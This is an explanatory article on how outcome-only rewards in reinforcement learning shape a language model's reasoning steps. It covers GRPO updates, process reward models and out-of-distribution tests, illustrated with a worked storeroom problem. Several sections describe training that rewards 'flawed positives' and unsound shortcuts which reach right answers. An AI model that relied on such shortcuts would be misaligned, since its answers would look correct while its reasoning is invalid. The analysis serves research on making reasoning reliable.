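# Learning correct reasoning steps from answer-level rewards, and how reasoning models hold up outside their training distribution

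## Steps, answers, rewards and unfamiliar tests

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Given a problem in arithmetic or logic, most current models write out some working, called the chain of thought, before they commit to an answer. This working can make a large difference to accuracy. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a model to give only the answer, and it solved 5.2% of a set of grade-school problems, compared with 20.6% for the same model with working.

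Developers can train a reasoning model using problems whose final answers they know. They let the model write a solution, check whether its final answer is correct without checking the steps, and adjust the model so that solutions with correct answers become more likely. It is not obvious how rewarding correct answers can improve the steps that lead to them, or by how much it does. It is also not obvious that a model trained this way, or trained to imitate written reasoning, will do any better on problems unlike those it trained on.

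These terms come from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by reward rather than by example. The model that writes solutions is the *policy*, formally a probability distribution over what to write next, given the problem and the text so far. A *rollout* is one complete sampled solution, including both reasoning and answer. An *outcome reward* scores the whole rollout by whether its final answer is correct, and a *process reward* scores a single step. When a program does the checking, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the common form in mathematics and code as one rollout followed by one outcome reward.

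### One problem, three solutions

A storeroom has 2 shelves. Each shelf holds 2 boxes, and each box holds 6 jars. Five jars break. How many are left?

| Solution | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 2 shelves × 2 boxes = 4 boxes | 4 × 6 = 24 jars | 24 − 5 = 19 | 1 |
| Wrong | 2 shelves × 2 boxes = 4 boxes | 4 × 6 = 26 jars | 26 − 5 = 21 | 0 |
| Flawed positive | 2 shelves + 2 boxes = 4 boxes | 4 × 6 = 24 jars | 24 − 5 = 19 | 1 |

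The last solution adds shelves to boxes, which makes no sense, and gets the right answer only because 2 + 2 and 2 × 2 are equal. A solution with the right final answer and at least one wrong step is a *flawed positive*, and it gets the same outcome reward as a sound solution. Real models produce flawed positives too. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, show one for a problem about face masks. The model correctly finds six masks a day, then writes that there are "2 days in a day", doubles the six, and gets the correct total of 12 for two days.

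There are two different things one might want to know about a step. *Step validity* is whether the step follows from the problem and the steps before it. *Step value* is the chance that a given policy, continuing from that step, reaches the right answer. In symbols, the value after step t is

V(s₁, …, s_t) = P(final answer correct | problem, s₁, …, s_t),

where the policy writes everything after s_t. The addition of shelves to boxes is invalid, but its value is close to 1 for any policy that can multiply by six and subtract five, because four boxes is exactly what the rest of the solution needs. The reverse also happens. Suppose a weak policy gets 4 × 6 wrong seven times in ten. Then the perfectly valid first step of the sound solution has a value of about 0.3. Swap in a stronger policy and the value rises, though not a word of the step has changed.

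So a step's value depends on both the step and the policy, while its validity is supposed to depend only on the step and its context. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to distinguish process reward models proper, which evaluate whether the current step is correct, from value models, which predict future success.

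Validity can also be hard to judge, mostly for steps that follow a mistake. In the wrong solution above, 26 − 5 = 21 is correct arithmetic, but the 26 is wrong. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) regard the status of such steps as debatable and ask their annotators only for the earliest error. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) follow the strict standard of a mathematics olympiad and count anything derived from a mistake as incorrect. Human labels can also reflect some of a step's value, because they can take into account where the step leads. The annotators working for Uesato and colleagues had to mark a step as a major mistake if it was incorrect or if the correct solution could not be reached without undoing it.

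### Reward models, from answers to steps

Outside training there is usually no answer key, but a reward model can predict the score a solution would get. An *outcome reward model* (ORM) predicts whether a whole solution is correct, and a *process reward model* (PRM) scores each step.

Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI built the ORM from which much of the later work descends, and called it a verifier. They released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps. They fine-tuned a model to write solutions, sampled 100 for each training problem, labelled each solution by its final answer alone, and trained the verifier on those labels. At test time they sampled 100 new solutions per problem and returned the one the verifier scored highest, which helped about as much as a thirtyfold increase in model size. They knew that solutions with flawed reasoning but correct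 answers would get positive labels. Their verifier also made a prediction after every token, and they rightly described it as a value function, since an ORM's score partway through a solution is an estimate of value learned from whole-solution labels.

Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, made the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a natural-language task, again GSM8K. They measured both the share of problems with a wrong final answer and the trace error, which is the share of right-answer solutions that contain a wrong step (flawed positives). A model trained to imitate human-written solutions got 22.3% of final answers wrong. A model trained only on whether its answers were right did nearly as well, at 23.5%, but its trace error was 19.8%, against 11.4% for imitation. The trace figures are noisy because they rest on 200 solutions per model and depend on how raters'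 judgments are combined. The 19.8% would be 7.9% if both raters had to see the error and 31.7% if one was enough.

A more surprising result was that the ORM's step-by-step predictions agreed with human judgements of the steps 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. It was apparently easier for the model to learn what a correct step looks like than to work out the final answer. The paper warns against assuming that this holds everywhere and that step labels are therefore hardly needed. In grade-school mathematics, a wrong step rarely leads to the right answer, so the valid steps are mostly the same ones that lead to correct answers.

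In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) returned to the question with a stronger model and harder problems. They collected about 800,000 human step labels on solutions to problems from MATH, a set of competition questions. The PRM trained on these labels picked out a correct solution for 78.2% of test problems and beat the ORM however many solutions there were to choose from. The comparison was not clean, because the two models had trained on different solutions, the ORM on ten times as many. A fair comparison needed far more labels than people could supply, so the team used their large PRM in place of human labellers and trained a series of small reward models on identical data. Step labels beat answer labels at every data size, from one solution per problem to 200. Because a model supplied the labels, this controlled experiment does not show that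 human labels win at every scale, although it is often described that way.

Their explanation is *credit assignment*, deciding which steps deserve credit or blame for the outcome. For a fully correct solution, the two kinds of label carry the same information. For an incorrect one, the answer label shows only that there is a mistake, while the step label shows where it is. Most solutions to hard problems contain a mistake, so knowing only that one exists helps little. Flawed positives, which reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, also accounted for part of the gap. Training the ORM on the large PRM's labels for whole solutions, instead of labels from the answer key, made it noticeably better, though still worse than the PRM.

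### What a step label costs

Checking a step requires following the argument, whereas an answer can be checked by comparing two strings. OpenAI's labellers had to pass a 30-question screening test, and the team then mixed control questions into their work to catch anyone whose quality declined. Harder problems need annotators with rarer expertise. For ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions with the first error marked, Zheng and colleagues hired annotators with doctoral-level mathematics, and even they were hesitant until they had reference solutions. Three experts labelled each solution, followed by a fourth and a fifth if the three disagreed. The experts never reached agreement on about 30% of solutions, which the team discarded. They were slowest to agree where labels matter most. Among the retained solutions with errors from Omni-MATH, the hardest source, the first three annotators were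 unanimous less than half the time.

Pandit and colleagues report that Hard2Verify, whose solutions are olympiad proofs by leading 2025 models, took over 500 hours of labour for 1,860 steps, or roughly a quarter of an hour per step. Reasoning traces have also been getting longer, so they take more time to read. This makes it appealing to score steps without step labels, for instance by restarting the policy after each step and counting how often it succeeds, which measures value.

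### Two tests of a step scorer

In the older test, *best-of-N*, a model generates N solutions to a problem, the reward model picks the one it scores highest, and that solution's final answer is checked. A PRM gives one score per step, so the scores have to be combined. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them, which gives the probability that every step is correct if each score is the probability that its own step is correct. Taking the lowest score instead made little difference (77.6%, compared with 78.2% for multiplying). Multiplying makes much less sense for scores that estimate value, since each score is already a forecast for the entire solution. Zhang and colleagues found that using the last score alone worked better for those scores.

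ProcessBench instead tests whether a model can identify the first wrong step in a solution, or declare that there is none. A PRM does this by flagging the first step that scores below some threshold. The reported F1 score is the harmonic mean, 2ac/(a + c), where a is the share of flawed solutions in which the model identifies the first wrong step and c is the share of correct solutions that it passes as clean. F1 is low whenever either share is low. One PRM in the study by Zhang and colleagues passed 95% of the correct Omni-MATH solutions but located the error in 4% of the flawed ones, which gave it an F1 of 7.7, compared with an ordinary average of about 50.

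The same study gave several scorers both tests. Best-of-8 here is average accuracy over seven benchmarks, with a 7-billion-parameter policy writing the solutions.

| Scorer | Best-of-8 | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 7B PRM, labels from restarting the policy | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| 7B PRM, labels from a language model acting as judge | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| 7B PRM, human labels | 64.9 | 56.5 |
| 72B ORM | 68.9 | 38.9 |
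| 72B PRM, labels on which restarts and judge agreed | 69.3 | 78.3 |

The three small PRMs rank in opposite orders on the two tests. Their order in the left-hand column is weak evidence, because they differ there by a single point and all score below a simple majority vote among the eight answers (66.2). The contrast between the tests is clearer for the two large models, which are almost level at choosing solutions but nearly 40 points apart at finding errors.

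The jars example shows how this happens. Best-of-N checks only the answer, so it doesn't penalize a scorer that rates the flawed positive highly. The same scorer fails on ProcessBench because it accepts the step that adds shelves to boxes. If a scorer that tracks validity perfectly had to choose between the wrong solution and the flawed positive, it might pick the wrong solution, which ends in 21, because both contain an error. Best-of-N would then mark it down. Flawed positives are common on hard problems. In ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues found a wrong step in 3.5% of the right-answer solutions to GSM8K problems and in 51.8% of those to Omni-MATH problems. Developers who tune a PRM for best-of-N may therefore end up with something close to an ORM. In four open PRMs that Zhang and colleagues examined, the lowest score fell on the final step, which contains the answer, in more than 40%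 of solutions.

Process reward models (PRMs) still depend on real step labels. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports that a PRM trained with large-scale step supervision had the best overall result on ProcessBench, and that a PRM trained on pseudo-labels did very badly.

ProcessBench is becoming too easy. In *OPV*, Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025) report that most long-reasoning models now score above 90 at detecting that a solution contains an error, and close to 80 at locating it exactly (they calculate F1 differently, so these scores are not comparable with those above). They attribute the high scores to the benchmark's solutions, which come from older models that make more elementary mistakes. The 72B PRM in the last row of the table scores 78.3 on ProcessBench but only 37.3 at the same task on the proofs in Hard2Verify.

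### What counts as unfamiliar

The flawed positive also shows why validity matters beyond the training set. As long as every storeroom has two shelves of two boxes, adding earns the same reward as multiplying. With three shelves of two boxes, adding gives five boxes instead of six. An *out-of-distribution test* has problems that differ from the training problems in a stated way, and the kind of difference matters.

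A change of *subject* might give chemistry problems to a model trained on jars and boxes. A change of *length* requires more steps of the same kind, as with jars in boxes on shelves in aisles in warehouses. *Recombination* requires familiar skills in an unfamiliar combination. For example, a model that has practised nested multiplication in some problems and percentages in others might have to find how many jars remain after a quarter of them break. A change of *wording* keeps the method but changes the names or numbers, or adds an irrelevant detail such as the colour of the lids. Real tests often mix these changes. When Uesato and colleagues tested their GSM8K models on the pre-algebra problems in MATH, both topic and notation changed. Every model got between 60% and 70% of the answers wrong, and the type of supervision made no noticeable difference.

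It is hard to be sure that a problem is unfamiliar to a model, because a problem missing from the reasoning data can still have appeared in the web text used for pretraining. Lightman and colleagues used string matching to search one of their training sets for MATH problems, but acknowledged that this can't rule out rephrased versions posted online. So they tested on exams published after the pretraining data was collected. On 234 such questions, the process reward model chose a correct solution 72.9% of the time, the outcome reward model 63.8%, and majority voting 61.3%. The outcome reward model did worse than majority voting in calculus, chemistry and physics taken separately, though each subject had only 45 to 60 questions.

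A question written after a model was trained cannot have been in its training data, but it may still be of a familiar kind, as when a new competition problem closely resembles a hundred old ones. Showing that a question is of a new kind requires knowing what the model trained on. Outsiders do not know this for the leading closed models, whose developers keep the training secret, and even open models usually come without a full list of their pretraining text. The strongest evidence about unfamiliar problems therefore comes from experiments in which the researchers chose the training data themselves, often using small models and artificial tasks.

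## How a reward for the final answer changes the steps before it

Training with an outcome reward changes individual steps by comparing many solutions to the same problem. These solutions share some steps and differ in others, and over enough of them, the steps that tend to come before right answers become more likely. This happens even though the reward doesn't show which steps in a solution were good or bad.

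### One update

The usual algorithm for RLVR is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) used it to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, starting from a model that had only learned to predict text. The reward depended on whether the final answer was right and whether the model had put its reasoning and answer between the required tags, but nothing constrained the reasoning itself. Accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

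For each problem, an update goes like this:

1. The policy samples a group of G solutions (16 in DeepSeek's case).
2. A program checks each final answer and assigns a reward R of 1 or 0.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward μ from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation σ. The result is the solution's *advantage*, A = (R − μ)/σ.
4. The optimizer adjusts the model's parameters so that every token of a solution becomes more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative, in proportion to A.

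To keep the policy from changing too fast, training limits how much a single batch of solutions can shift the probabilities and penalizes drift away from a reference copy of the model. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second large network to predict the reward from each point in a solution. GRPO doesn't need this network because it compares each solution's reward with the group's mean.

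Suppose the policy samples eight solutions to the earlier storeroom problem (2 shelves, 2 boxes on each, 6 jars in each box, 5 jars break). Four begin by multiplying shelves by boxes and four by adding them. One solution in each set then writes 4 × 6 = 26. The other six answers are right, so the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Every token of a right solution gets an advantage of +0.58, and every token of a wrong one gets −1.73.

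| Step | In right solutions | In wrong solutions | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 = 4 boxes | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 + 2 = 4 boxes | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 × 6 = 24 jars | 6 | 0 | +3.46 |
| 4 × 6 = 26 jars | 0 | 2 | −3.46 |

The update favours the correct product over the incorrect one, although nobody labelled either step. It does not favour multiplying shelves by boxes over adding them, because both lead to the right answer three times in four.

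Real groups are rarely so even. If both slips had come after the multiplication, the valid first step would have totalled −2.31 and the invalid one +2.31. Such chance differences average out over many groups, leaving the effect of step value. In a large group, solutions that open with a step of value V have an average advantage of (V − μ)/σ. Later steps should be compared with whatever else the policy might have written at the same point, since making one continuation more likely makes the others less likely. An outcome reward therefore trains the policy to write valid steps only to the extent that they have higher value than the alternatives.

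Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out the exact size of the update. If k of the G answers are right, then, leaving aside the two restraints,

update = σ × (s̄₊ − s̄₋), with σ = √(k(G − k)) / G.

Here s̄₊ is the average, over the right solutions, of the parameter change that would make each one more likely, and s̄₋ is the same average over the wrong ones. The difference between the two averages sets the direction of the update, and σ scales the update. An evenly split group has the largest σ, 0.5. A unanimous group has a σ of zero and produces no update, because there is nothing to compare. If a policy solves a problem one time in twenty, about two-thirds of its groups of eight will contain only wrong answers. Bay and Yearick calculate from recorded solve rates on 215,608 mathematics problems that 44% of groups of eight would be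 unanimous.

Two popular variants handle σ differently. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by it, and DAPO discards unanimous groups and samples more problems to replace them. Dividing by σ shifts weight towards problems that the policy nearly always fails or nearly always solves, because σ is small for those problems and the advantages are correspondingly large, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also notes. A group with one right answer in eight has a multiplier two-thirds as large as an evenly split group's with the division, but less than half as large without it.

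Implementations also differ in how they handle solution length. The original GRPO first averages the loss over the tokens within each solution, so each token of a long solution counts for less. Most training libraries now average over all the tokens in the group, according to *PrAg-PO* (2026). All of these versions give the good and bad steps within a solution the same advantage.

### Why sound reasoning gains on average

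This procedure should make sound chains of thought more common if they reach the right answer more often than unsound ones. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) formalized this idea as a theorem about GRPO in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They call a chain correct (here, "sound") if it is logically accurate and complete. Let p be the share of the policy's chains that are sound, α the probability that a sound chain ends in the right answer, and β the same probability for an unsound chain. The main assumption is that α > β. They also assume that the group is large enough for the mean and standard deviation of its rewards to converge to their expected values, and that it contains both right and wrong answers.

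The proof is short. The mean reward is

μ = pα + (1 − p)β.

A sound chain earns α on average, so its average advantage is (α − μ)/σ. Substituting for μ gives

sound: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ
unsound: −p(α − β)/σ.

Since α − β is positive, the first is positive and the second is negative. Wen and colleagues conclude that the share of sound reasoning chains rises with training, even if it starts low.

Suppose that 30% of chains are sound, that sound chains reach the right answer 90% of the time, and that unsound ones do so 20% of the time. The mean reward is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41, and the standard deviation is √(0.41 × 0.59) ≈ 0.49. Sound chains then have an average advantage of about +1.00, and unsound chains about −0.43. The averages come from four kinds of solution:

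| Chain | Answer | Share of all solutions | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Right | 27% | +1.20 |
| Sound | Wrong | 3% | −0.83 |
| Unsound | Right | 14% | +1.20 |
| Unsound | Wrong | 56% | −0.83 |

Unsound chains do worse on average only because most of them end in a wrong answer. A flawed positive, meaning an unsound chain that reaches the right answer, gets the same +1.20 as a sound solution. Flawed positives make up 14 of the 41 rewarded solutions (34%).

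The theorem does not establish whether this 34% falls during training. If training multiplied the probability of every right-answer solution by the same factor until the wrong answers disappeared, the policy would go from 30% sound chains to 66%, as the theorem predicts. The other 34% would still be flawed positives, and β would have risen from 0.2 to 1. Wen and colleagues instead expect β to fall as training removes spurious routes to the answer. In a training run, they found that the share of right answers with sound reasoning rose slowly.

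That improvement probably comes from the rewards on other problems, since the rewards on a single problem can't produce it. A model uses the same parameters for every problem, so a habit that gets the right answer by coincidence on one, such as adding the number of shelves to the number of boxes, loses reward on others, as long as the training set includes problems where it fails.

### Shortcuts that beat the sound method

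The assumption that α > β compares average success rates, so it can hold even when an unsound shortcut succeeds more often than sound reasoning. In the example above, suppose one solution in ten uses a shortcut that gives the right answer 95% of the time, and the remaining unsound chains succeed 7.5% of the time. Unsound chains still succeed 20% of the time overall, so every condition of the theorem holds. But the shortcut's average advantage is +1.10, compared with +1.00 for sound reasoning, so training favours the shortcut.

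The definition of soundness also makes the assumption look safer than it is. An accurate and complete chain will almost always end in the right answer, so α is high nearly by definition. But a model that starts with a valid method may still make mistakes carrying it out, and a long calculation may leave more room for mistakes than a guess based on the question's wording. If the valid method gives the right answer 60% of the time, counting the attempts with mistakes, and the guess does so 80% of the time, the first step of the guess has the higher value. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption can fail and that training may then reinforce incorrect chains. They suggest that human feedback or guidance from other models' solutions may be needed in such cases.

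The same algebra also shows that any other property that goes along with right answers becomes more common. Wen and colleagues substitute "long" and "short" for "sound" and "unsound" to explain why DeepSeek-R1-Zero's solutions grew longer during training. By the same reasoning, the reward neither favors nor discourages a property unrelated to right answers. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was often hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the successor model, DeepSeek-AI added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered performance. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports that RLVR can raise accuracy without shaping the chain of thought in tasks where the model doesn't need it.

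### A task that requires steps

The theorem assumes that the policy already writes some sound chains. It is harder to explain how a model first learns to follow a step-by-step procedure. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) explain this in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, for a task simple enough to analyse completely.

The input is a shuffled list of arrows that form two separate chains of n points each, followed by a starting point on one of the chains. The model must name the last point of that chain. For example, given the arrows C→F, A→D, F→B and D→E and the starting point A, the answer is E. The model writes one point at a time and stops when it writes the end of either chain. It gets a reward of 1 if this is the right end and 0 otherwise, so guessing between the two ends gives an average reward of 0.5.

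A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can't do this reliably for long chains if it answers immediately. It has a fixed number of layers and passes its input through them once for each token it writes. Assuming a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory, Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that for any fixed number of layers, there are chain lengths at which the accuracy of an immediate answer stays below 100% by a definite margin. The same is true if the model can write only a fixed number of intermediate steps. If it can write as many steps as the chain requires, a single layer is enough, because at each step it only has to find the arrow that leaves the point just written and write the point at the other end.

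A model can earn full reward by following the arrows, but also by stepping backwards most of the time, forwards occasionally, and almost never across to the other chain. The second model will wander for a very long time, but it will nearly always finish at the right end. Since the reward depends only on the last point, it earns the same reward as a model that walks straight there.

Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that policy gradient, the family of training methods that includes GRPO, nevertheless arrives at the straight walk if enough of the training examples are short, meaning that they start near the end of their chain. If a fixed share c of examples start within some constant distance of the end, then after training time of order n²/(cε²), every step the model writes is a correct step forward with probability at least 1 − ε, even on examples longer than any in training. If instead every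 training example requires more than some fixed fraction of the n steps, the model's behaviour barely changes for a time that grows exponentially with n.

The reason lies in what happens when an untrained model strays. Early on, it sometimes jumps two or more places instead of moving to a neighbouring point. After such a jump, the symmetry of the task makes it equally likely to finish at either end. The probability of a right answer is therefore

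S = (1 − h) × S₀ + h × ½,

where h is the probability of at least one jump and S₀ is the success rate without any. To get a rough sense of scale, say that each step has a 40% chance of being a jump. A four-step walk avoids jumping 13% of the time, and a forty-step walk does so about once in 750 million attempts. On short examples, rollouts that went straight to the end are noticeably overrepresented among the right answers, because a detour gives more opportunities to jump. On long examples, the right answers are nearly all coin tosses.

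A long example can therefore contribute little to learning even when it looks ideal by the measure that Bay and Yearick use. If half the group is right and half is wrong, σ is at its maximum, but s̄₊ − s̄₋ still averages out to almost nothing when the right solutions don't differ systematically from the wrong ones. Learning requires both a split group and something in the steps that accounts for the split.

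A model trained on short examples can solve longer ones because a step forward is the same operation everywhere on the chain. To test this, Ran-Milo and colleagues trained a single-layer model on chains of twelve points, with starting points at most four steps from the end, and tested it on starting points up to eleven steps from the end. It solved every test example by walking straight along the chain. A model trained and tested on starting points from the whole chain did slightly worse, answering 99.3% of examples correctly and walking straight along the chain in 94.2%.

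The result is impressive, though the test was only mildly unfamiliar, since nothing was new except the number of steps the model had to write. The chains had twelve points in both training and testing, so the inputs were equally long and the model had seen every kind of arrow.

### The same effect in language models

Ran-Milo and colleagues also trained two ordinary language models of about 3 billion parameters with GRPO, rewarding only the final answer and its format. Each problem was a shuffled list of equations in which every variable was 0 or 1 and depended on up to two others. The model had to find the value of one variable, and the length of the longest chain of dependencies leading to that variable set the difficulty level. All tests used the hardest level, 15.

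| Training problems | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Level 15 only | 52.9% | 50.2% |
| Levels 1 to 15 | 96.2% | 99.3% |
| Levels 1 to 10 | 91.6% | 98.6% |

Since the answer is always 0 or 1, guessing gives about 50%. Training on exactly the kind of problem in the test barely helped, while training only on easier problems worked well. Variety in difficulty does not explain the gap, since training the Qwen model on three levels gave 96.8% when they were 5, 10 and 15, but 52.9% when they were 13, 14 and 15. Training only on very simple problems also failed to carry over to the hardest ones.

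A smaller model, already trained on written solutions to similar but easier problems, showed the same pattern less strongly. It solved 43% of the hardest problems after training on them alone, compared with 85% after training on a mixture. A problem counts as solved here if any of 128 attempts is right, which is a much looser standard than the one used in the table.

The trained models also seem to have used a sensible method. On problems with a single line of dependencies, another language model judged that 98 of 100 right-answer solutions traced the dependencies back from the target and then computed the values forwards. The judge was told to classify the strategy and ignore correctness, so its verdicts are evidence about the method but provide little evidence that each step was valid. The task also leaves few alternatives, because no shortcut in these equations works nearly as often as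 solving them. Word problems written by people allow many more alternatives.

The proofs rest on much stronger assumptions than the experiments. They cover a one-layer network with linear attention, a simplified form of the operation by which a transformer draws on earlier tokens. Only part of the network is trained, it starts out treating all points alike, and it can output only points, never the same one twice in a row. Training follows the exact average gradient in infinitely small steps, with no sampling noise. The model must also start with a slight preference for stepping forwards over backwards, standing in for what it learned in pretraining. The proof of success requires every training example to be either quite easy or quite hard, which Ran-Milo and colleagues believe is an artefact of their method. The main effects remained when they dropped these simplifications in experiments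 on the chain task. The language-model results are good evidence that the effect is real in larger networks, but they come from one family of artificial problems.

Other work supports starting with problems that the policy can sometimes solve. *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) proves that the number of samples needed grows only polynomially with the size of the problem if training moves gradually from shallow problems to deep ones, or gives away the first part of each solution and then shortens the hint. In the experiments of *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), training organized by difficulty enabled the model to solve some problems that it had previously failed in all 256 attempts. Such a problem produces no update under GRPO until the policy solves it at least once, so progress on it has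 to begin with other problems.

### How much an answer reveals about the steps

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that under certain conditions a learner with only outcome rewards needs at most polynomially more data than one with a reward for every step. They argue that the difference in information between answers and step labels is smaller than it appears from the experiments of Lightman and colleagues and from how badly training on answers alone can fail.

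In their setting, the learner has a fixed collection of N solutions written by an earlier policy, each with a total score. The total is the sum of unknown rewards for the individual steps. The learner picks, from a list of M candidate reward functions that includes the true one, the function whose step rewards best add up to the recorded totals. It can then fill in the missing step rewards and hand the data to any algorithm that requires them. For a new policy, the error in its estimated average score is at most a constant times

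H^(3/2) × √(C × log(M/δ) / N),

where H is the number of steps in a solution, δ is the probability that the guarantee fails, and C measures *coverage*.

Coverage describes how well the old solutions represent what the new policy does. For each situation and each step the new policy might take there, the ratio is the probability that the new policy reaches that situation and takes that step, divided by the same probability for the old policy. C is the largest of these ratios. It is small if the old policy reasonably often did everything the new policy does, and infinite if the new policy does something the old one never did.

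The ratio can be far larger for a whole solution than for a single step. Suppose a solution consists of thirty choices between two options, the old policy chose at random each time, and the new policy always takes the first option. If the situation at each point doesn't depend on earlier choices, the ratio is 2 for every step but 2³⁰, or about a billion, for the whole solution. Because outcome rewards apply to whole solutions, researchers had generally expected the whole-solution ratio to matter, but Jia and colleagues show that the per-step ratio is enough.

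A fitted reward function might overrate one step and underrate the next by the same amount, and still get every total in the data right. A new policy might then take the overrated step without the underrated one. The proof addresses this problem using situations that the old policy reached often and by different routes. What happens after such a situation does not depend on how the policy got there, so the data contain many combinations of earlier and later steps. If the fitted totals are accurate for nearly all of these combinations, the error over the earlier steps must be about the same for every route into the situation, and the error over the later steps must be about the same for every route out. The fitted total is therefore also accurate for a new policy that combines familiar parts in a new way.

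This argument guarantees accurate totals but not accurate rewards for individual steps. If the fitted function added 0.3 to every step that leads into some situation and subtracted 0.3 from every step that leads out of it, all totals would stay the same. The theory also assumes that step rewards add up to the outcome reward. Marks for validity do not, since the flawed solution to the storeroom problem has only two valid steps out of three and still earns full outcome reward. The theorem therefore concerns how much data it takes to learn to get right answers, and it would still hold if many of those answers came from invalid steps.

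Even for right answers, the conditions are difficult to meet with language models. The next token can depend on all of the text so far, so the "situation" includes every earlier choice, and two solutions that differ in their first word are never in the same situation again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of steps then reduces to coverage of whole solutions, and the factor of a billion returns. One could avoid this by treating all solutions that have established "there are 4 boxes" as being in the same situation, however they are worded. Networks presumably do something like this to some degree, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

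The polynomial factor also matters. With everything else fixed, the amount of data the bound requires grows with the cube of the number of steps, so solutions twice as long need eight times as much.

The theorem also applies only to data already collected. GRPO generates its own data, so it has nothing to learn from if the policy never writes a useful step. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) studied learners that explore for themselves and found an algorithm that needs only polynomially many attempts when a single dataset could cover everything the policies under consideration might do. Without that condition, outcome rewards can be far worse than step rewards. Chen and colleagues construct a two-step problem in which the number of attempts needed with outcome rewards grows exponentially with the number of unknown quantities in the reward. With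 a reward after each step, it grows only with the square of that number.

Jia and colleagues suggest that any advantage of step labels in practice probably comes from the limits of current algorithms, not a lack of information in the answers. That may be right, but better data efficiency in principle does little for someone training with those algorithms. In the analysis by Ran-Milo and colleagues, training on long chains alone takes exponential time even though they assume exact average gradients, which amounts to an unlimited supply of rollouts.

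## Whether answer-only training produces sound reasoning

A chain of thought can be sound in three ways: its steps can be valid, the model can use them to reach its answer, and a reader can recover the answer from them. It may have some of these properties without the others. In the storeroom problem, the solution that adds shelves to boxes contains an invalid step, but the model may well have relied on it, and anyone who follows it will get 19. A model that had memorized the answer could write three valid steps and use none of them. A model that wrote only "find the number of jars, then subtract the broken ones" would make no invalid step, but a reader couldn't get 19 from that without the question. All three solutions would receive the same outcome reward.

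### Right answers in many attempts

RLVR usually makes a single attempt more accurate, but whether it lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve before is less clear. Researchers test this with Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts at a problem has the right final answer. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue et al., 2025) compares models trained with RLVR to their base models (the same models before that training). The base models score lower at K = 1, but they improve faster as K grows and eventually overtake the trained ones. The paper concludes that a base model already contains all the reasoning paths its trained version uses, and that RLVR only makes the successful ones come up more often. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from an analysis of the network's internals. It reports that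 RLVR improves behaviour by changing the model's final output distribution, without reshaping its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

One right answer among many attempts is weak evidence of reasoning. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times per problem would get about 64% of them right at least once. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) makes the point more generally using Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model gets right in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. Pass@k is the average of Cover@τ over all values of τ, weighted by k(1 − τ)^(k−1). At k = 1,024, half of the weight falls on values of τ below 0.07%, where a lucky guess counts as much as a reasoned answer.

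Wen and colleagues, whose theorem predicts that RLVR makes sound chains more common, replied to Yue and colleagues with a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K. An attempt succeeds only if its answer is right and a judge (another language model) also accepts its reasoning. If n of G sampled solutions are successes, the estimate for either measure is

1 − (G − n choose K) / (G choose K).

They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after RLVR on mathematics problems with whole-number answers, for K up to 1,024. On plain Pass@K, the base model caught up as K grew, as Yue and colleagues had found. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed well ahead at every K on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The 2025 result is stronger evidence because that exam came out after the base model's training data ended. The other three benchmarks gave little support to the reply to Yue and colleagues. On MATH-500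 and AMC 2023, the base model could already solve the problems with sound reasoning within a few tries. On Minerva, which has many physics problems and free-form answers, RLVR brought no improvement. The evidence for the reply therefore comes mainly from two exams and one trained model.

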